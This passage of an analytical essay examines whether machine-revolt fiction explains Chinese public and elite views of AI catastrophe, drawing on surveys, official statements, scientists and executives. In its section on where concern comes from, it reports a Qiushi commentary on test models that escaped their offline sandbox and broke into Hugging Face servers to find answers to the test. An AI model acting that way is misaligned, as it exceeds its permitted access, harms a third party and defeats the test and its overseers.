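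Carpenter found in earlier research that the "killer robots" label did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons, though it seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign.

These results count against the idea that robot films easily frighten the public, but they don't rule out smaller effects. With two groups of 500 people and a yes-or-no question, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 9 percentage points, but they could easily miss a difference of 3 or 4.

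More importantly, Carpenter and Young tested whether reminding people of familiar stories changed their opinions, without showing them a film, but the argument about China is that people grew up without those stories. Most Americans already know about the Terminator, so a reminder may add little to the effect of decades of exposure. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons doesn't show that films change opinions either, because people who already distrust machines may be drawn to films about them. Later surveys linking science fiction viewing with attitudes to AI have the same problem.

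*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, which is set in oppressive or ruined societies. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. A story about a murderous computer might therefore make people angrier at the company that built it, rather than simply making them more afraid of computers.

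The political scientist Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people judge a danger by the examples that come to mind. History provides hardly any examples of a new technology ending the world, so people borrow them from films. Drezner gives no data of his own, but the argument leads to a testable prediction. People who use AI every day can draw on experience when a pollster asks about products and services, but they have no experience of extinction. Fiction could therefore influence what they think about an AI catastrophe while having almost no effect on the polls that commentators usually quote.

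No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading a story about a machine revolt changes Chinese participants' attitudes to AI. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could write two versions of a short story that differ only in whether the machine obeys its makers or turns on them at the end, and give each version to a random half of the participants. They should ask about AI on the same day and again a few weeks later, since an effect that fades quickly could not explain a lasting national difference.

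The experiment would need about 980 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. This assumes that 17 percent of those who read about the obedient machine would think that AI could threaten human existence, the same share as among the students, compared with 22 percent of the other group. Repeating the experiment in the United States would show whether the story has a stronger effect on people who have encountered fewer like it.

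### Japan and its friendly robots

In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a comparison of attitudes to robots in seven countries. The American participants were the most positive, and the Japanese participants did not match the stereotype of a robot-loving public. This does not fit the idea that friendly robots in fiction make a public enthusiastic about real ones, since Japan has Astro Boy and many other lovable machines. About half the participants came from online communities for AIBO, Sony's robot dog, so the study is weak evidence about whole populations, but if anything that should have favoured Japan's reputation.

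Recent polls also show little enthusiasm for AI in Japan. In 2025, Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with eight statements about AI, and Stanford HAI notes that Japan consistently had some of the lowest levels of agreement. A 2026 poll by Ipsos and Google asked how excited people were about using AI for companionship, a use close to what Astro Boy might have prepared Japanese people for. Very few Japanese respondents were extremely excited, and 18 percent answered "don't know", the highest share of any country.

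A defender of the link with fiction could reply that gentle stories make people less afraid without making them enthusiastic, and that Astro Boy had this effect in Japan. Ipsos (2026) does report low levels of both nervousness and excitement there. In Australia, by comparison, 67 percent were nervous and 36 percent excited.

People in some countries are less inclined than others to agree with survey statements, whatever the subject. This would lower the Japanese figures for both excitement and nervousness, and the many "don't know" answers suggest that something like this may be affecting the results. A general tendency to agree explains the Chinese results less easily, because it would raise both figures, and in China only excitement is high.

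Japan is therefore strong evidence against the idea that friendly robot stories are enough to make a country enthusiastic about AI. It doesn't show whether such stories reduce fear, because even if people in Japan are calm about AI, the reason could be something else, such as the long experience with industrial robots that Fung and Etienne suggest.

### What comparisons between countries can show

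Comparing China with the United States can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the two countries differ in too many other ways, such as growth, political system and the price of chatbots. Adding countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria or Germany would help if somebody measured what share of the popular robot stories in each country, including foreign films, end in revolt. No such measurement seems to exist. Even with 30 countries, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and researchers would still have to separate the effect of fiction from that of income or trust in government using very few cases.

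Even if revolt stories and public worry were strongly correlated across countries, the people who watch the stories would not necessarily be the ones who worry. Americans who never watch science fiction might be just as anxious about AI as those who do, because of what they read in the news or hear at work.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. In the Pew survey, 73 percent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. The experts presumably grew up with much the same films as the public, so their knowledge of AI, or the fact that many of them earn a living from it, seems to affect their answers far more than the films do.

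In some countries, attitudes toward AI have changed too quickly for fiction to explain, because a country's stock of stories grows slowly. In India, the share of people who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 points in France. Something else must be causing these changes, although stories could still set the level around which opinion moves.

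*The Wandering Earth 2*, in which the computer MOSS plans to destroy humanity, reached tens of millions of viewers in China in early 2023. The share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 78 percent in 2022 to 83 percent in 2024, and later to about 87 percent. The film may have frightened some viewers, and optimism might have risen faster without it, but any such effect was too small to stop the rise.

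## What Chinese officials, scientists and company leaders say about AI catastrophe

While the Chinese public was becoming more hopeful about AI, Chinese officials were talking more openly about losing control of it. In November 2026 the Communist Party's main theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. This is some evidence against the last two steps of the inference from fiction, that Chinese elites share the public's view of AI and that they therefore think a catastrophe is unlikely.

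Officials, scientists and company leaders have different reasons to speak or keep quiet about AI catastrophe, so their statements need to be considered separately.

### Officials

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that humanity had to face several questions, beginning with how people should get along with machines that have started to think. According to Xinhua's full text of the speech, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. He also said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly safeguards against loss of control must improve.

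He did not describe what losing control would involve or mention extinction. He listed openness and innovation before safety in his four recommendations, and he compared AI to a champion horse that should run both fast and steadily. A government expert committee had already used the phrase about human control in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it in 2023.

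Xi has since used the phrase in his meetings with Donald Trump. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), it appears in China's account of their White House talks in September 2026, along with a proposal that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. The two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xinhua's report of that meeting had only one sentence on AI risk, after Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

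After the talks, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report mentions neither agreement, so the Chinese account of the talks shows concern about control but no commitment.

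The warning about survival had appeared three days before the Shenzhen meeting, in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide, a writer who signs as Qing Yuan discusses deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and errors by military algorithms. Qing Yuan also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of runaway improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even put human survival at risk.

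According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post also cautions that some people may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The looser translation doesn't soften the warning much, because the reference to human survival remains.

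The warning takes up only about 2 percent of the essay. Much of the rest is about unequal access to AI, slow international rule-making and countries that impose export controls. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing AI down, and suggests that governments start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, so Qing Yuan probably does not expect a catastrophe soon. But *Qiushi*'s website republished the warning in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

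Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about AI on 13 September, a few days after warnings from American AI researchers had alarmed the United States. According to Catherine Thorbecke's opinion column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Chen put social stability first, naming deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare". He put cyberthreats that expose sensitive and personal information second and did not mention human extinction. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

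Chen takes AI very seriously, but his worst case is a political threat that people create with AI's help. His ministry exists to prevent such threats, which explains his priorities at least as well as any fiction he might have read.

State media have occasionally gone further than any of these officials. *Superintelligence development*, a February 2026 commentary in China Daily, argues that slowing down and building a foundation for safety would be better than risking an irreversible situation. It places the greater responsibility on countries with advanced AI. China Daily publishes in English for foreigners, so the commentary is better evidence of what China wants others to hear than of what its leaders privately expect.

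None of these statements gives a probability. "Might threaten human survival" could mean a chance of one in three or one in ten thousand, so the phrase can be evidence that the danger has become acceptable to mention in a Party journal, but not that the leadership considers it likely.

### Scientists

In 2015, long before most officials discussed the subject, Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that could surpass the human brain. He chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows his views over a decade, along with those of Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo.

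In the 2015 article Huang hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and would carry human evolution further, but admitted that nobody knew whether it would bring angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness", by which they seem to have meant an AI that understands its situation and evades control.

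Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, saying that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, but his own academy has not produced much safety research.

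Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came to the subject later and has put more resources into it. He argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, as a 45-degree line on a graph. His laboratory supports one of the largest groups of AI safety researchers in China and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. One of its main projects, SafeWork-R1, aims to build safety in from the start, though its training methods are similar to those of ordinary advanced models.

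Zhang Bo helped found the field of AI in China and leads Tsinghua University's institute for AI. He told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as clever as humans, but had already lost control of machines with rudimentary intelligence. He was talking about neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. Zhang sees loss of control primarily as an engineering fault that gets more serious as machines improve. If machines become more intelligent than people, he says, people will lose control of them, so governments should restrict such systems.

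Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. He may still be sincere, and he made his reputation in AI decades before such products existed.

A more recent example among scientists is Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. He is the researcher who said that the computer MOSS in *The Wandering Earth 2* showed the danger of an AI without emotions. In 2023 he signed an international statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. On 9 January 2026 the Party newspaper People's Daily printed a conversation between him and one of its commentators, Peng Fei, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. The choice of Zeng suggests that the paper was not trying to keep the subject from its readers.

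None of these four scientists dismisses the danger, but they are a poor sample of Chinese AI researchers because their interest in safety is the reason people write about them. Chinese researchers as a whole certainly hold a wider range of opinions, as researchers do elsewhere.

Foreigners have often missed this discussion. At an American congressional hearing in 2025, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected that China was having no similar conversation about the risks. By then Huang had been writing about them for ten years, mostly in Chinese. The speeches and articles behind these accounts were mainly for Chinese audiences, so they are hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners.

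### Company leaders

In August 2019, Jack Ma, co-founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, gave the best-known dismissal of AI danger by a Chinese founder in a debate with Elon Musk in Shanghai. Musk warned that people underestimated AI. Ma said he did not consider it a threat, and that people could never be controlled by machines they had invented. His reason was a belief about the limits of machines, which he could have held whether or not he had seen films about robot uprisings.

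Alibaba's ambitions for AI have grown much larger, and it now publicly embraces both AGI and superintelligence. NBC News examined this shift in October 2025, in an article to which Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET contributed. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarizes the article as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications. Alibaba's desire to build superintelligence implies that the company thinks it is possible, but doesn't show whether it considers the technology dangerous.

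In July 2026, Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), sent his staff a short letter about a two-year plan called "Touch High". 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a commentary whose title calls Zhipu the Chinese company most like Anthropic, lists the letter's four priorities: tasks that take an AI a long time to complete, systems of autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and safety governance. The commentary explains safety governance as a necessary limit on AI as it surpasses human intelligence.

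By November, Tang was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, as a critical route to AGI. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang thought it could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. Many American executives take a similar position, calling a technology dangerous while building it as fast as they can.

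Tencent's chief AI scientist is more relaxed and calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs concludes from remarks like these that Chinese companies are now convinced that AGI is coming, but have not thought as much about what a much more capable AI would do afterwards. That would explain why they discuss self-training models mainly as products. This is one observer's impression, though, and companies may keep their more worried discussions private.

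Some of the strongest feelings come from employees below the leadership. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that spread widely in China. Irene Zhang translates much of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming skills within a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same models if he stopped. He also thought it would be disastrous for Anthropic to control the most advanced AI permanently.

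Readers on Chinese technology forums mostly sided with him, and some called the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alarmist. These are employees and forum users, not company heads, but founders recruit from this group. If many of its members regard talk of catastrophe as an American tactic, a founder who takes it seriously may struggle to persuade them.

### Where the concern comes from

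On 24 July 2026, *Qiushi*'s website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?), a commentary signed Zhong Yan that is unusually open about its sources. Zhong starts with an incident from earlier that month, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay off the internet, but they found a security flaw, got online and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they had worked out that it might hold material about the test. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

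Zhong then turns to foreign thinkers, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that uses up the Earth to make paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal. Zhong also cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI completely. Zhong describes Musk as worried too and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as sceptical. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

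Zhong mentions *The Terminator* once, when reporting that American internet users called the incident a rehearsal for the film. The film makes the news more vivid but isn't needed for the argument, which relies on Bostrom's paper-clip machine, a case of harmful obedience on the scale of five plot types.

Other Chinese concern about AI also follows events and research abroad. Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* translates a September Global Times report, taken from the American outlet Axios, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Huang Tiejun signed a letter organized by an American institute, and his 2021 classification of risks resembles earlier Western ones. Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule came soon after a similar graph from METR, an American organization that tests AI models.

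Foreign warnings can also backfire, as the forum users' contempt for Amodei shows. Hinton gets a warmer reception, perhaps because he no longer works for a company and does not ask governments to keep chips from China.

A few of them mention fiction. Zeng Yi drew a lesson from MOSS, and the Hong Kong researcher Pascale Fung credits a children's story with her interest in robots. Liu Shengyu's images are all of people using machines against other people, or being left behind by those who do. He describes the future as a choice between communism and *Cyberpunk 2077*, a Polish video game in which corporations dominate a violent city. In the second future, a few companies keep the best AI for themselves and everyone else has to use weak versions. Liu also expects to keep working as a "mecha pilot", steering AI agents like the giant robots of Japanese animation.

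Neither Xi's speech nor Qing Yuan's essay mentions a novel or film. This is only weak evidence that fiction didn't influence them, because a head of state would look frivolous citing *The Terminator* in a speech on global governance, and people often forget where they first came across an idea. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that Chinese AI researchers have read the science fiction and heard the predictions of doom. If so, they know the kind of story that Chinese culture lacks according to the strong claim, though perhaps from foreign fiction.

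### The Three-Body trilogy as business language

Chinese executives borrow from Liu Cixin mainly to talk about competition. Their most common borrowing is *jiangwei daji*, "dimensional strike" or "dimensionality-reduction attack", which comes from the weapon in *Death's End* that flattens the Solar System from three dimensions to two. In business it means entering a market with an advantage so great that existing companies cannot respond. For example, a phone maker that starts selling cars with much better software might boast of a dimensional strike on traditional carmakers.

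Someone who uses the phrase "dimensional strike" in business usually takes the part of the alien attacker. The victims in the novel are the whole human race, but in business they are just rivals, and the phrase expresses admiration for whoever can deliver the blow. People also say that AI will deliver a dimensional strike on some older industry, but they mean AI as a weapon that somebody still owns.

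The "dark forest" is similarly used to describe markets in which any company that attracts notice may come under attack. Chinese social media users compare American restrictions on chip exports to China with the sophons, which hold back human physics in the trilogy.

Chinese elites use Liu Cixin's trilogy, the most famous Chinese story about extinction, to talk about rivalry, but there is little sign that they use it to talk about AI catastrophe. Xi, Qing Yuan and Zhong Yan do not use it when they discuss loss of control. The exceptions are Liu and the venture-capital firm that applied the dark forest to AI systems. An executive who thinks of business as a dark forest might become less willing to slow down, since one lesson of the books is that a competitor can leap ahead without warning.

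### A test of timing

Chinese official language about AI has changed within a few years, faster than a country's stock of fiction changes. If a lack of machine-revolt stories had kept Chinese elites from worrying about AI, their concern should have stayed low while such stories were scarce.

In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati and Creemers analysed four Chinese documents from 2022 and 2023, including a white paper from a state research institute and an article by a deputy science minister. The concerns in these documents are undesirable content, national security, data leaks, unemployment and American dominance. Neither analyst mentions machines escaping human control. Four translated documents cannot represent a whole government, so the sequence below includes other examples.

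| Date | Speaker or document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Huang Tiejun | Machines may surpass the human brain, with uncertain results |
| September 2021 | Government ethical norms | AI must stay under human control |
| 2022 and 2023 | The four documents in Arcesati and Creemers | Content, national security, jobs and American power |
| November 2023 | The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed with other governments | Advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm |
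| September 2024 | A national standards committee's AI safety framework | AI might one day try to seize control from humans |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Safeguards against loss of control must keep up with AI |
| November 2026 | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | AI might threaten human survival |

The rise is real but less sudden than comparing those four documents with the *Qiushi* essay suggests. Scientists had the idea first, a technical committee wrote it down in 2024, and it appeared in a Party journal two years later. Part of the change is also in what foreigners notice. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts had long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and will matter enormously.

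Progress in real AI is much more likely than fiction to have made Chinese officials take the danger seriously. *The Wandering Earth 2* could also have influenced them, since it came out in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. But Zhong Yan cites OpenAI, Bostrom and Hinton without mentioning MOSS, the film's AI.

A simple formula shows what the timing can and cannot rule out. Let *C* be how seriously elites take the danger, *S* how familiar they are with revolt stories, and *E* the evidence from real AI systems:

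*C* = *a* + *bS* + *cE*

If *S* hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, nearly all the increase in *C* must have come from *E* or from something the formula leaves out, such as diplomacy. In that case, people can become worried about AI without revolt stories. This doesn't show that *b* is zero, because Chinese elites might be even more worried if they had grown up with stories about Skynet.

Stories could also change *c*, making people react faster to new evidence. A lack of such stories would then make Chinese officials respond more slowly than American ones to the same event. The Hugging Face incident offers a rough check. Zhong's commentary appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure and treated the break-in as something people had long feared. One commentary can't show how quickly officials respond in general, but people unfamiliar with the idea would be unlikely to react this way.

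Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports the two leaders taking nearly the opposite positions from those their countries' fiction would suggest. A president can oppose international rules and still fear AI, so these positions do not directly measure concern. They do show that a national tradition of stories about killer computers is a poor guide to policy.

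The most serious objection to the timing test is that official statements may serve diplomatic aims. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) that countries now compete over how AI risk is defined. She writes that American talk of existential risk from frontier models puts Silicon Valley at the centre, as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" supports its case for shared governance.

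The *Qiushi* essay fits that pattern. Right after the sentence about human survival, Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone, and later recommends the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai. Zhong Yan uses the OpenAI incident to criticize America's market-led approach. However, a warning can be both useful and sincere. *Qiushi* is a Chinese-language journal that tells Party members how to think about policy, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only for foreigners. The 2024 safety framework also included loss of control in its guidance for China's own developers.

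Fiction may affect what people pay attention to more than what they say they believe. An official might agree, if asked, that AI could threaten humanity, but think first of deepfakes. Chen Yixin's priorities and the small space that *Qiushi* gave to survival are both consistent with this. But Chen's job is to protect political stability, so he would have put it first in almost any circumstances. To test this, researchers could measure how much of each official text on AI concerns loss of control, and compare ministries with different duties. If attention varied mostly by ministry, a shared national imagination would explain little of it.

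Concern about AI may have the least effect on what people do inside the companies. Liu Shengyu understands what AI will do to his own profession but keeps building it because he thinks stopping would change nothing. Tang Jie has made safety governance one of Zhipu's four priorities, but another is a model that trains itself, which could make human oversight harder. Two days before his letter, the company placed HK$31.375 billion in new shares, and according to 字母榜 it plans to spend all the proceeds by the end of 2027. The proportion spent on safety will be better evidence of how seriously Zhipu takes the danger than anything in the letter.
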